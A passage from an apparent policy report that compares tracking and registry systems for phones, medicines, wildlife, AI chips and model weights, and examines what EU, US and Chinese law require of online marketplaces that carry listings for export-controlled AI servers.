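Every phone that connects to a mobile network has a 15-digit number called an IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity). The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, issues the first eight digits to the manufacturer (*SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy*, 2026). The manufacturer assigns the next six to the individual phone and calculates the last from the other 14. The last digit catches typing errors but not forgeries, because anyone can calculate it. Even a random 15-digit number has a one-in-ten chance of passing the check.

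When a customer reports a theft, the operator can block the phone on its own network and add the IMEI to GSMA's global block list. Manufacturers, insurers and companies that own many phones can also add numbers. Only operators that have committed to checking and blocking phones continually may download the list, but others can look up a single phone. CTIA, the American trade association, has a free checker that gives a red or green result. According to its *FAQs*, more than 170 organisations in over 45 countries supply the data. Green means only that the phone was not on the list at the time of the search.

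A block on a stolen phone still works if the thief changes the SIM card, but may fail if the thief changes the IMEI. Thieves can do this on some phones, though it is a crime in Britain. If they copy the IMEI of someone else's lawfully used phone, a block could cut off both phones. GSMA's registry therefore marks IMEIs known or suspected to be duplicates.

Exporting the phone is a simpler way around the list. In the British Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Darren Scates, the Metropolitan Police's technology chief, said that GSMA blocking covered about 10 per cent of the world's network operators, with poor coverage in most of Africa and the Far East. Londoners reported about 80,000 stolen smartphones in 2024. The police gave Apple and Google a sample of around 4,000 IMEIs, and from the companies' records it appeared that about three-quarters of stolen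 phones went abroad, with 28 per cent going to Algeria and 28 per cent to China or Hong Kong. A phone that cost £1,000 or more new still sold for £300 to £400 on the street.

The police had been asking Apple and Google since October 2023 to refuse their online services to any phone with a stolen IMEI, because those services reach every country. Apple's Gary Davis worried that someone could falsely claim to own another person's phone and get it blocked. He said more than 1,000 people a month already tried to impersonate Apple's users to obtain their data or delete their accounts. Google's Simon Wingrove replied that Google identifies customers by their accounts and already lets them use those accounts to lock their phones. But Vodafone had told the police that it saw no significant abuse of network blocking, and an operator can quickly undo a mistaken block.

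Apple later strengthened its own locks by turning on Stolen Device Protection by default for all users in 2026, according to LBC's *Police push for phone companies to be forced to make stolen handsets*. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that criminals had been reactivating most stolen phones a few months earlier but were now reactivating only a minority. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports his figures as a drop from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent or less. The Metropolitan Police's written announcement, *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, is vaguer and mentions only that "a significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated.

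A rough calculation shows what such a fall would do to the price. Suppose that a stolen phone is worth £350 if it works and £100 for parts (the second figure is invented). Its expected value to a handler is:

with 80% reactivated: 0.8 × £350 + 0.2 × £100 = £300

with 20% reactivated: 0.2 × £350 + 0.8 × £100 = £150

The price halves, but it cannot fall below the value of the phone's parts unless the maker also stops those parts from working in other phones. Apple has begun to do this by tying some parts to the owner's account.

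Phone theft in London has fallen too. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 39,793 offences from January to August 2026, 19 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. The locks probably helped, but the police also made hundreds of arrests, and robberies had been declining since early 2024. Thieves have adapted by posing as trusted organisations to trick victims into giving up the passwords that unlock their phones.

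### Medicines

Prescription medicines sold in the European Union generally carry a unique code and a seal or similar device that shows whether someone has opened the pack. The manufacturer issues the code under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161*, which has applied since February 2019. A square barcode contains the product code, serial number, batch number and expiry date. The serial number must be random enough that a counterfeiter has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a valid one.

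According to Hello Pharma's *EU FMD Serialization Requirements*, manufacturers upload the codes to a central hub, which sends them to a database in each country where the medicine will be sold. A pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over. If the code is valid, the pharmacist "decommissions" it, which marks it as used. Wholesalers and medicine regulators can check codes too, but patients generally cannot.

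The last scan makes copied codes much less useful. If a counterfeiter prints the code from one genuine pack on 1,000 fakes, the first of the 1,001 packs to reach a pharmacist passes, and the other 1,000 set off alerts. The pack that passes is probably a fake, so the system does not reliably separate genuine packs from fakes, but it limits each code to one sale.

Such a system also needs very few false alarms. FiMVO (2026), which runs the Finnish database, reports that about one check in 10,000 raised an alert in 2025, a record low. Finnish pharmacies and wholesalers make around 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, so at that rate they would get about 45 alerts a day. Many alerts come from mistakes such as scanning the same pack twice, but someone still has to look into them.

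The United States chose a different design in its Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013. Packs also carry a serial number, but no central database holds the codes. Each seller sends the next company an electronic record of the packs in the shipment and keeps a copy. An investigator with a suspect pack asks each company in turn where it got the pack. The Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, phased in the electronic requirements over several years, and the last exemption, for small pharmacies, was due to end in November 2026.

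Both systems protect the lawful supply chain. Someone who buys pills from an illegal website gets a pack that no pharmacist has scanned, so a convincing barcode on it doesn't show that the pills are genuine.

### Wildlife products

Most animals and plants in trade have no individual number. CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, regulates cross-border shipments of over 40,000 species. It bans commercial trade in wild specimens of the most endangered ones and requires an export permit for most of the others. An agency in the exporting country issues the permit after deciding that the specimens were legally obtained and the trade will not threaten the species. Customs officers check permits at the border, but shoppers usually cannot look them up. A few goods, including crocodile skins and caviar, also need their own tags or labels.

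An inspector first has to identify the species. An expert may be able to identify a feather or a whole shell by sight, but meat or carved bone may need a DNA test, which compares a short stretch of the sample's genetic code with a library of known species. Tanning and heating can destroy the DNA. Inspectors can distinguish elephant ivory, which CITES restricts, from mammoth ivory, which it does not, by the fine crossing lines on a polished cross-section. These lines usually meet at more than 115 degrees in elephant ivory and less than 90 in mammoth ivory. Radiocarbon dating can show whether an elephant was alive after the nuclear tests of the 1950s, which helps expose new ivory sold as antique.

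None of these tests can show that a permit is genuine or that its claims are true. Smugglers forge permits, reuse old ones, or describe wild animals as captive-bred, a category with looser rules. Chinese zoos imported dozens of chimpanzees from Guinea around 2010 on permits that described them as captive-bred, although Guinea had no facility that could have bred them. A DNA test would not have revealed the fraud, because it would only have confirmed that the animals were chimpanzees. In 2013, CITES recommended suspending commercial wildlife trade with Guinea. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of illegal trade that the permit system stops, because most of the trade that gets past it goes unrecorded.

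### The goods side by side

Laws differ between countries, especially on possession, so the last row gives only the usual position.

| | Artwork | Phone | Medicine pack | Wildlife product | AI chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Description and photographs | IMEI | Serial code | Usually none; the permit covers a shipment | Serial number, plus a secret key in newer chips | Hash of the exact file; a watermark if the owner added one |
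| Survives tampering | Usually, since damage lowers the value | Not always | No, if someone repacks the medicine | The species often does; the paperwork does not | The key does; the label does not | The hash does not; similarity tests and watermarks often do |
| Accessible register | Yes, free to the public | Yes, in some countries | For pharmacies, wholesalers and regulators | Mostly for officials | None public | None public |
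| Perfect copying | No | The number, but not the phone | The code, but not the medicine | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Remote disabling | No | Yes | The code only | No | Nvidia says its monitoring software cannot | No |
| Recoverable | Yes, even decades later | Yes, though many go abroad | Yes, but usually to be destroyed | Sometimes, but a dead animal stays dead | Yes, while it still has value | One copy at a time |
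| Mere possession illegal | Usually only if the holder knows it is stolen | As for art | Usually not for a patient | Depends on species and country | Apparently not in China; in the US, storing or using one can be if the holder knows of an export violation | Can be in the US if the holder knows and means to profit |

The rules in the possession row affect what police can do when they find a restricted item. In a country where the owner of a protected parrot must prove its legal origin, police can seize the bird without knowing who smuggled it. Local police who find a B300 chip in a Shenzhen warehouse have no similar reason to act.

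### A chip is like a phone that never needs a network

Of the other goods, phones are the most similar to chips. Both store an identifying number in their electronics, run the maker's software and can report to the maker over the internet. But a phone buyer wants to make calls and install apps, so the phone has to keep contacting companies that could refuse it service. A data centre can run a chip for years without contacting Nvidia. Phones have a smaller gap of this kind. GSMA's *Mobile devices* notes that a phone blocked by mobile networks can still use Wi-Fi. To disable diverted chips as Apple disables phones, Nvidia would have to build in a lock that stops a chip from working unless Nvidia regularly approves it, which lawful customers would probably resist.

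A phone theft also has a victim, who usually notices quickly and wants the phone blocked. When a shell company buys servers to smuggle them, nobody in the deal has a reason to report them missing. Nvidia or BIS would have to fill a blocklist from its own investigations, which would miss many diverted chips. A "green" result would therefore mean even less for a chip than for a phone.

False reports, which worry Apple, would be much more serious for chips. A mistaken block leaves one person without a phone until someone corrects it, but a false list of serial numbers could shut down a data centre, and a competitor might submit one on purpose. A register that only warned buyers and marketplaces would avoid most of that danger, though it would not stop anyone from using a smuggled chip.

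Better security for one product can also move crime to another. IBTimes UK cites an American report that iPhone thefts in London fell by 24 per cent within months of Apple introducing its first activation lock in 2013, while Samsung thefts rose by 3 per cent. If Nvidia alone locked its chips, smugglers would have some reason to turn to other makers' products, though buyers may have fewer alternatives because much AI software depends on Nvidia's chips.

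### Clean records and false papers

An unrecorded antiquity and a chip with a false paper trail can both pass a check against a register of stolen goods, because nobody has reported a loss. The seller may also have a plausible invoice. However, every genuine chip has a factory record, so an investigator with its serial number can at least find the first buyer, while a looted antiquity has no earlier record unless the looters made one. In 1995, police found thousands of photographs in the Geneva warehouse of the antiquities dealer Giacomo Medici, some showing objects still covered in soil, and investigators later matched many to pieces in museums. A chip dealer's seized invoices and messages could similarly help investigators trace illicitly sold chips.

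An art register can also be useful even if it takes decades to produce a match. A stolen painting that reappears after 40 years may still be worth returning, and the chance of a match makes it hard to sell in the meantime. A chip loses much of its value within several years. A match that takes five years may help convict a smuggler, but it will not deprive the buyer of much useful computing power.

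The European medicine system detects copied labels when the same code appears twice, but that check would have missed the alleged Supermicro scheme. Each label would have appeared only once, on a dummy server, because the customers in China had no reason to scan the real servers into a database. The check works for medicines because pharmacists scan nearly every lawful pack at the final sale and don't want to sell fakes. An AI server has no such final sale and may change owners several times. The American medicine law would be easier to adapt, since chip makers, server builders and distributors already have much of the information needed. Lawmakers could require each of them to pass chip serial numbers to the next buyer and to answer an investigator within a day or two.

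The wildlife system has the legal problem most similar to that of chips, because identifying a python skin or a B300 does not settle whether its sale is legal. But the rules for the most endangered species put more of the burden of showing that a sale is legal on sellers. In the European Union, selling a specimen of these species generally requires a certificate or another exemption, so a missing certificate is a good reason for suspicion. Most sales of AI chips inside the United States need no licence, so a missing licence is not suspicious in itself.

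### Weights fit none of these systems well

INTERPOL's photo search can match a picture taken from a new angle in poor light, though it will sometimes be wrong. In that respect it is closer to comparing samples of two models' weights than to checking a hash. Unlike a painting's owner, a laboratory cannot safely publish a detailed description of its stolen weights.

A hidden mark in each customer's copy of the weights would act somewhat like the serial number on a medicine pack. But a pharmacy deactivates a medicine's code when it sells the pack, and weights have no equivalent step. Thousands of people can run copies of the same marked file at once on their own computers without contacting a register that could detect the duplicates.

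The largest difference is what the owner gains from recovery. When police return a stolen painting, the owner has it again and the thief doesn't. A laboratory still has its original weights, so it can only try to reduce the number of other people who have a copy. This helps most if one of them was about to post the file publicly.

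## What the law requires of marketplaces

A marketplace can carry an advertisement for an illegal sale without breaking the law itself, at least until it learns enough about the sale, and legal systems differ on how much is enough. Suppose a researcher finds Foshan Runli's offer of 80 B300 servers, said to be in Malaysia and deliverable to Russia through Hong Kong, on three shopping sites, one each in the European Union, the United States and China. The researcher reports the offer to all three sites and points out that the sale would need a US licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse.

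### A report to a European site

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's general law on websites that store or pass on other people's material. A site is not liable for an illegal listing if it does not know about it or removes it promptly after finding out (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022). Governments may not oblige sites to monitor everything their users post, so the system depends heavily on reports. Every site that hosts users' material must let anyone send a notice electronically and must then decide what to do, a procedure called notice and action. The notice should give the listing's exact address, the reasons for thinking it illegal, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith.

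The EU's Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or through an activity such as a sale. A notice that cites only the US Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules therefore does not legally oblige a European site to act, so the researcher needs to cite an EU or member state law that the listing breaks.

The EU's sanctions on Russia are the law most likely to cover Runli's offer. Regulation 833/2014 bans selling anyone in Russia dual-use goods or a long list of other technology, including many processors and computers, even if the goods have never been in Europe. A German dealer who posted the same advertisement would be offering to break that law. Runli is Chinese, and the regulation binds foreign companies only for business they do at least partly in the EU, but selling through a European marketplace may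 well count. If the marketplace is an EU company, it is bound whether or not Runli is, and it must not provide brokering or other services connected with such a sale. The regulation excuses people who had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach, but a site that had read the researcher's notice could not easily claim that it had none.

An offer to deliver only to China would be harder to judge, because the EU has no general ban on selling AI chips there. Its Dual-Use Regulation requires a licence to export items on a common list, but it mainly covers goods leaving the EU, so it would rarely apply to servers in Malaysia.

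Even for servers in Rotterdam, the answer depends on technical details that most listings omit. The list's long-standing entry for computers measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. It covers machines above 70 trillion operations a second, after multiplying the speed by 0.9 for vector processors (those that work on many numbers at once). AI models mostly use shorter numbers, and Nvidia cut the B300's 64-bit speed to make room for them. In trillions of operations a second, the two servers compare as follows:

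eight H100s: 8 × 34 × 0.9 ≈ 245

eight B300s: 8 × 1.25 × 0.9 = 9

Under this entry alone, an exporter would need a licence for the older server but not for the newer one, which is much faster at AI work. The lower multiplier for other processors, 0.3, gives the same result. The EU added more entries for advanced computing in 2025, and some member states have their own lists, so a moderator would have to check those too.

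Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a notice makes a site legally aware that a listing is illegal only if a diligent operator could recognise this "without a detailed legal examination", which few moderators could carry out. An offer to deliver to Russia might meet that standard, but an advertisement for an H100 server in Rotterdam would not, because the seller could still apply for a licence before shipping it.

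National authorities have stronger powers. A court or agency acting under EU or national law can order a site to remove a particular listing, and the site must report what it did. An authority can also order a site to hand over information about a particular user, but only information the site already has. BIS cannot issue either order, but it can send a notice like anyone else or ask a European government for help.

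The DSA also requires marketplaces to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised as expert, careful and independent of the platforms. An institute that studies export controls could apply for this status. It would have to publish a yearly report on its notices, and the regulator could withdraw the status if too many were inaccurate. Marketplaces decide on priority notices sooner, but they still have to determine whether the listing is illegal.

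Sites must tell the police about a suspected crime only if it threatens someone's life or safety, which an unlicensed server sale ordinarily would not. A site could therefore remove Runli's advertisement without reporting it, and the authorities might never learn of the offer.

Some marketplaces must also identify their sellers. Under the DSA, before a business can offer goods to consumers in the EU, the site must obtain the seller's contact details, identity document, payment account details, any trade-register number and a promise to sell only lawful goods. The site must make its best efforts to check this information, and must keep it until six months after its contract with the seller ends. These rules apply only to sites where consumers can buy from businesses, and the DSA defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession, which excludes nearly every buyer of a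 $1 million server. The rules therefore do not cover purely wholesale sites or messaging channels where buyers cannot complete a purchase.

Small companies are exempt from the rules on trusted flaggers and seller identity, but they must still accept notices. The usual limits are 50 employees and €10 million in annual turnover. A marketplace's turnover is its commission, not the price of the goods, so a specialist site that charged 1 per cent could handle €1 billion of chip sales a year before reaching the €10 million limit.

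A site can also ban restricted chips in its own terms and remove listings for them, whether or not the sale is legal. This is probably the simplest course for a European site that wants to act on the researcher's report. The site must still tell the seller why it removed the listing. On all but the smallest platforms, the seller then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and can take the dispute to an independent body whose decision is not binding.

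Stolen model weights fit the European definition of illegal content better than chips do. Under a 2016 directive, member states have laws against the unlawful disclosure of trade secrets, so a private model posted on a public hub can be illegal content wherever the buyer lives.

### The sellers an American site must identify

The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces in the United States to collect and verify information about "high-volume" sellers. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, a seller is high-volume if it has made at least 200 separate sales of new or unused consumer products on the site, worth at least $5,000 in total, in any continuous 12 months of the past two years. The marketplace must suspend a seller who does not provide the information within ten days of a request, according to JD Supra's *INFORM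 Act Aimed to Curb Online Sales*. Once a high-volume seller's annual revenue on the site reaches $20,000, buyers must be able to learn who the seller is.

This law covers hardly any of the trade in AI servers. The FTC's guidance for sellers defines consumer products as goods "normally used for personal, family, or household purposes". A gaming card qualifies, but an eight-chip server that uses as much electricity as several homes does not. Used goods, including second-hand servers, don't count towards the threshold. Even if servers were consumer products, a dealer could sell 199 of them for $1 million each without becoming a high-volume seller.

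According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Online Consumer Marketplaces INFORM Act* (2023), the Act also appears not to cover marketplaces aimed at organisations or those that sell only digital goods. That would exclude most wholesale sites for AI hardware and a site that sold only model weights. A general marketplace might still have checked Runli, because some sites may find it easier to check all sellers of new goods than to track every seller's sales. A site must do one or the other, according to Michigan State University's *The INFORM Consumers Act as a Brand Protection Tool*.

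### Section 230 and the eBay cases

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. eBay relied on it when the US government sued in September 2023 on behalf of the Environmental Protection Agency. The government accused eBay of selling, offering or causing the sale of more than 343,000 devices that defeat vehicle emission controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Complaint Alleging Environmental Violations*. It also alleged unlawful sales of at least 23,000 pesticide products, even after the agency had ordered eBay to stop. eBay said that it banned illicit goods and used software and staff to search for them, but that some sellers evaded detection, as quoted in Value Added Resource's *eBay Cites Section 230 Protections In EPA Suit Defense*.

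A federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed the case a year later. She found that eBay had not sold the goods under the environmental laws because it had never possessed or owned them, according to the legal blog internetcases. She also ruled that Section 230 protected eBay because its help to sellers "does not materially contribute to the products' alleged unlawfulness", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules eBay Not Liable for Selling Harmful Products* (2024). The government appealed but dropped the appeal in April 2025, according to *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025) by Sidley, a law firm that has represented eBay. The dismissal stands, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

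Four months later, the federal appeals court that covers New York showed that this protection can have limits. EZ Lynk sold a device and a phone app that drivers allegedly used to install software that disables emission controls. A trial judge had dismissed the government's case under Section 230, but the appeals court let it continue because the government had adequately alleged that the company "directly and materially contributed" to the illegal software. The decision, described in Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025), did not settle whether the allegations were true. A site that gives every seller the same blank listing form resembles eBay, while one that helped Runli design a route to Russia would be closer to EZ Lynk.

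Section 230 offers no protection against federal criminal charges. Goldman notes in *eBay Isn't Liable for Merchants' Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws* that eBay could invoke it only because the government had brought a civil case.

eBay's other dispute with the government ended very differently. In January 2024 it agreed to pay $59 million over thousands of pill presses and capsule-filling machines sold through its site. US drug law requires the identification of buyers of these machines, sales records and reports to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The government alleged that eBay had done none of this properly. U.S. Department of Justice's *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations* adds that hundreds of the buyers had also bought moulds for imitating real medicines. According to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *eBay and the Department of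 Justice settle over pill press sales* (2024), eBay denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Because the company settled, no court decided whether Section 230 would have protected it.

*Stop the Presses! DEA and DOJ Fine eBay for not Reporting Sales* (Gilbert, 2024) points out that the case against eBay did not involve the sale of any controlled drug. The government could pursue eBay because Congress had attached specific duties to pill presses, which are otherwise lawful machines. Congress has attached no such duties to AI servers. If it wanted marketplaces to record who buys AI servers, the pill-press law would be a good model, and a better one than the INFORM Act, which requires information only about sellers.

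Section 230 is a more difficult obstacle for a laboratory whose weights appear on an American hub. Its exception for intellectual-property law leaves room for copyright notices, but Congress specified in 2016 that the federal trade-secret statute does not count as intellectual-property law under other federal laws. A hub can therefore probably use Section 230 to defeat a civil claim under that statute, although the person who uploaded the weights cannot.

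### When a platform knowingly assists a sale

US export law poses a greater risk to a marketplace than the laws that eBay faced, because a marketplace can violate it without being the seller. BIS regulations forbid anyone to aid a violation, or to sell, finance, forward or "otherwise service" goods with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignored facts it had.

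It is unsettled how this applies to a site that only displays an advertisement. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that social networks were not liable for aiding a terrorist attack just because terrorists had used their ordinary services. That case concerned a different law, but a marketplace would surely cite it. Courts have not ruled on the situations below, so the last column is an estimate.

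| What the American site does | What it knows | Likely risk under export law |
|---|---|---|
| Displays Runli's advertisement | Nothing about it in particular | Low |
| Leaves the advertisement up | The researcher's notice, and the offer to deliver to Russia | Moderate, and higher if the site deliberately avoids looking into it |
| Takes payment, or stores and ships the servers | The buyer's address is in Russia | High, because the site is servicing the sale itself |
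| Goes on promoting the seller | BIS has told it about a specific illegal shipment | Highest, with possible criminal charges |

Section 230 might be a defence to a civil penalty in the first two rows. It would be much weaker in the third, since taking payment and shipping goods are not publishing. The maximum civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, which would be $160 million for servers worth $80 million.

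US sanctions are stricter still, because the Treasury can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was dealing with a forbidden customer. In 2020 Amazon paid $134,523 after its screening failed to stop orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, among other places. A site that handles payments for chip sales would need to screen both buyer and seller.

The American site should therefore take the researcher's report more seriously than the European site has to, even though US law has no general notice procedure for export violations and sets no deadline for removing the advertisement. Once someone has pointed out the offer to deliver to Russia, the site can no longer safely process the order.

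### A report to a Chinese site

China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, gives platforms more explicit duties regarding sellers than US law does. A platform must verify each merchant's identity, address and business licences, and recheck them regularly. It must pass identity information to the market regulator and the tax authorities, and keep transaction records for at least three years. If it discovers a merchant selling goods that Chinese laws or regulations prohibit, it must take action and report the sales to the authorities. As enacted, the law allows fines of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, for breaching these duties.

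The duty to act covers goods that China prohibits. BIS's refusal to license a B300 does not make the chip a prohibited good in China, so the researcher's report does not oblige the Chinese site to remove Runli's advertisement. The site may still remove it under its own rules, as Alibaba has done with some other sensitive goods.

A Chinese platform also takes some legal risk if it cites US law as its reason for removing a listing. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the injured party sue. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that helping to enforce US restrictions on Huawei's AI chips might break this law. The warning concerned a Chinese company's products, and it is uncertain whether a court would take the same view of a platform that removed Nvidia listings.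 A platform could avoid the question by citing missing documents or misleading claims instead.

Some chip listings may break Chinese law for reasons unrelated to BIS. For example, a merchant who offers an H200 without Beijing's import licence may be dealing in smuggled goods, which would give the platform a duty under Chinese law. China's 2020 Export Control Law also specifically forbids third-party e-commerce platforms from serving exporters who are violating it, whereas US regulations cover platforms only through general wording. But that law protects China's own controls, so it would help BIS only where both countries happened to restrict the same transaction.

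### Fines in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent penalties were for weak systems rather than particular listings. Under the DSA, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess how their services spread illegal goods and take measures to reduce the risk. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the Chinese-owned marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online retail, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*. In the Commission's own test purchases, a very high percentage of selected chargers failed basic safety tests.

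The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. News Ghana's *EU Fines Temu €200m Over Dangerous Baby Products* (2026) gives the 2024 revenue of Temu's parent company as $54 billion, which would allow a fine of about $3.2 billion. Temu was fined €200 million (roughly $230 million), about 7 per cent of that maximum. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted Temu's plan for improvement on 26 October. Three weeks later, the Commission announced preliminary findings in a second case. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* lists ineffective product checks, weak moderation and an ineffective system for punishing sellers.

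On 20 July 2026, the EU fined AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site, €550 million, the largest fine so far under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU fines AliExpress $628M for failing to curb illegal products* (Pala, 2026) reports that the site had too few moderators and overestimated how well its software found illegal goods. Sellers could also avoid compliance checks by putting goods in the wrong category. A chip seller could do the same by listing an H100 server under computer cases. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026).

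The AliExpress case also shows that a promise to check sellers may achieve little. In June 2025, the company made binding commitments that covered identifying traders, among other things. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reports that the Commission found the commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification.

American penalties under the INFORM Act have been far smaller than the European fines. In September 2025 Temu agreed to pay $2 million over allegations that it failed to give shoppers required information about sellers and a proper way to report suspicious ones. None of these cases concerned AI chips. The European fines give very large platforms little reason to look for chips that only the US restricts, because the DSA's risk rules define illegal content the same way its notice procedure does.

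### The case for stronger seller checks

Checking sellers more thoroughly would make it harder for them to start again after a removal. Jahangir notes that sellers whose products are taken down often change their listings or return under new identities. If the site has verified a seller's bank account and company registration, it can recognise the same person behind a new account, and an investigator with a legal order can obtain the details. Such checks also leave platforms' legal immunity unchanged, which is partly why the American Action Forum, in *INFORM Consumers Act*, preferred the bill that became the Act to more drastic proposals.

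Runli, however, would probably have passed, because it is a registered company and traded under its own name. Whether a sale breaks export law depends much more on the buyer and the destination than on the seller. A rule modelled on the one for pill presses would require a record of both, though a smuggler could still set up a shell company with genuine papers and a Malaysian address.

The cost of checking sellers depends on how many the rule covers. Suppose a proper check costs $200. Checking a million sellers would cost $200 million, but checking only 1,000 who offer AI servers would cost $200,000, less than a fifth of the price of one B300 server in China. A rule confined to these sellers would be cheap for a large marketplace, but it would need a way to find sellers who list servers in the wrong category.

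Mistaken removals are harder to avoid. In the earlier example of a marketplace monitor, most alarms were false. If a site faced a fine for every illegal listing it missed but no penalty for removing a lawful one, it would have good reason to delete everything the software flagged. The DSA's complaint rules give sellers some protection, but the independent body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in complex cases, by which time a dealer selling a used server may have lost the buyer.

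The paperwork would also burden small sellers more than large dealers, who already have compliance staff. Someone who trades from home may not want to publish an address, although the INFORM Act lets such sellers withhold part of it. Some would sell to a larger dealer at a lower price, while others would move to messaging channels with no paperwork. Dishonest sellers could move just as easily, so the burden would fall mostly on honest ones.

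A threshold based on the number of chips, like the one in Grunewald and Fist's proposed register, would exempt people selling a single card. But a marketplace could link a smuggler's several small accounts only if it had collected at least bank account details from sellers below the threshold.

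## How police and platforms cooperate over other goods

The law gives marketplaces considerable freedom in how they look for illegal goods, so conservation groups, museums, brand owners and police forces have made their own arrangements with them, most of which are voluntary. In some, outside experts find illegal listings and the platform removes them. In others, the platform reports suspicious buyers to the police, or police forces in many countries search at the same time.

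Many of these schemes publish a count of what they have removed, but that count cannot show that a trade has shrunk. If a seller reposts the same server after each of ten removals, the count rises by ten and the server is still for sale.

### Conservation groups flag wildlife

Three conservation groups, WWF, TRAFFIC and the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW), launched the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online in 2018 with 21 companies. About 40 companies now belong, including Alibaba, eBay and Meta, and together they run more than 50 sites and apps. Each company has one of the three groups as its main contact. The groups explain which species are protected, train moderators, supply search terms and meet the companies as often as once a quarter, according to Mongabay's *Coalition against online wildlife trafficking shares little evidence of success* (2022).

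Volunteers called "cyber spotters" also search the sites and report what they find. The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online's *2024 Progress Update* (2024) counts 38,000 reports from these volunteers, more than 4,000 shared search terms and 3,050 trained company staff. The volunteers have found hundreds of new code words and tricks for avoiding detection, which the coalition uses to train its own software.

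The companies also have their own software. eBay trains a separate image-recognition model for each wildlife product. According to the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online's *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild* (2025), Baidu's program screened 430,000 suspicious images and correctly identified 40,000 as showing the targeted products. It helped to remove 15,000 posts, fewer than four for every 100 suspicious images.

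The coalition's headline figure is the number of listings and suspected sellers that its companies have blocked. It stood at 24.1 million in September 2024, after 79 months, and Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online's *63.3 million blocked* gives the total for the end of 2025. The monthly averages are:

to September 2024: 24.1 million ÷ 79 ≈ 0.3 million

October 2024 to December 2025: 39.2 million ÷ 15 ≈ 2.6 million

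The coalition largely attributes the nearly ninefold increase to new AI detection at companies such as Alibaba and Meta. Wildlife trafficking itself almost certainly did not grow that much. Mongabay points out that an earlier jump, in the coalition's third year, came mostly from new members joining. The total also combines listings and accounts, and the coalition does not publish each company's share.

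At its launch, the coalition aimed to cut online wildlife trafficking by 80 per cent by the end of 2020, but it quietly dropped that target. A TRAFFIC director told Mongabay that measuring progress had proved nearly impossible and too expensive, and a critic pointed out that the coalition never had a baseline. Each company now has its own action plan and goals, which the coalition keeps private.

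In *Wildlife has a Facebook problem*, outside researchers Gray and Haysom (2026) analysed wildlife advertisements from ten countries between April 2024 and March 2026. They found nearly 22,000, worth about $66 million, with about three-quarters on Facebook, according to Eco-Business' *Illegal wildlife trade thrives on Facebook, report says*. Facebook's owner, Meta, has belonged to the coalition since 2018, and more than half of the pages and groups selling animals appeared after it joined. The researchers chose where to look, which may partly explain Facebook's share, but the company's filters had still missed these advertisements. Facebook declined to say how much wildlife content it had removed, the Miami Herald reports.

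Only 12 per cent of the posts were in English, but most of the moderation was in English. A scheme to detect chip sales would have the same difficulty with posts in Chinese and Russian.

In March 2025, IFAW's French branch became the first conservation group to gain trusted-flagger status, which obliges most platforms in the European Union to give its notices priority. IFAW sent 16 notices about 118 listings during the rest of that year, according to its *2025 Annual Trusted Flagger Report*. Platforms removed 87 of the listings, kept 16 after reviewing them, and did not respond about the other 15.

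Facebook removed all 48 of the listings that IFAW reported to it. Gray told Mongabay that when he reports something clearly illegal to Facebook, he gets an automated message saying that it breaks no rules. Official status seems to make a large difference to how Facebook responds, although 48 listings are a small sample.

The 16 refusals all came from the Dutch site Marktplaats, which argued that sellers offering protected animals were not obliged to mention a permit. The European Commission has told IFAW in writing that offering an animal without the required certificate is illegal, but the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to check that the certificate exists. An export-control institute that reported chip listings would probably get the same answer and have a weaker counterargument, since most chip sales need no licence.

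### A museum questions sellers on eBay

English law requires anyone who finds potential treasure, such as old gold jewellery or a hoard of old coins, to report it. The British Museum runs the Portable Antiquities Scheme, which records what metal detectorists and other members of the public dig up. In October 2006 the scheme signed a memorandum with eBay, under which a small team would watch eBay's British site and ask sellers whether they had reported their finds and had the right papers. eBay paid nothing towards the work, according to The Register (2006).

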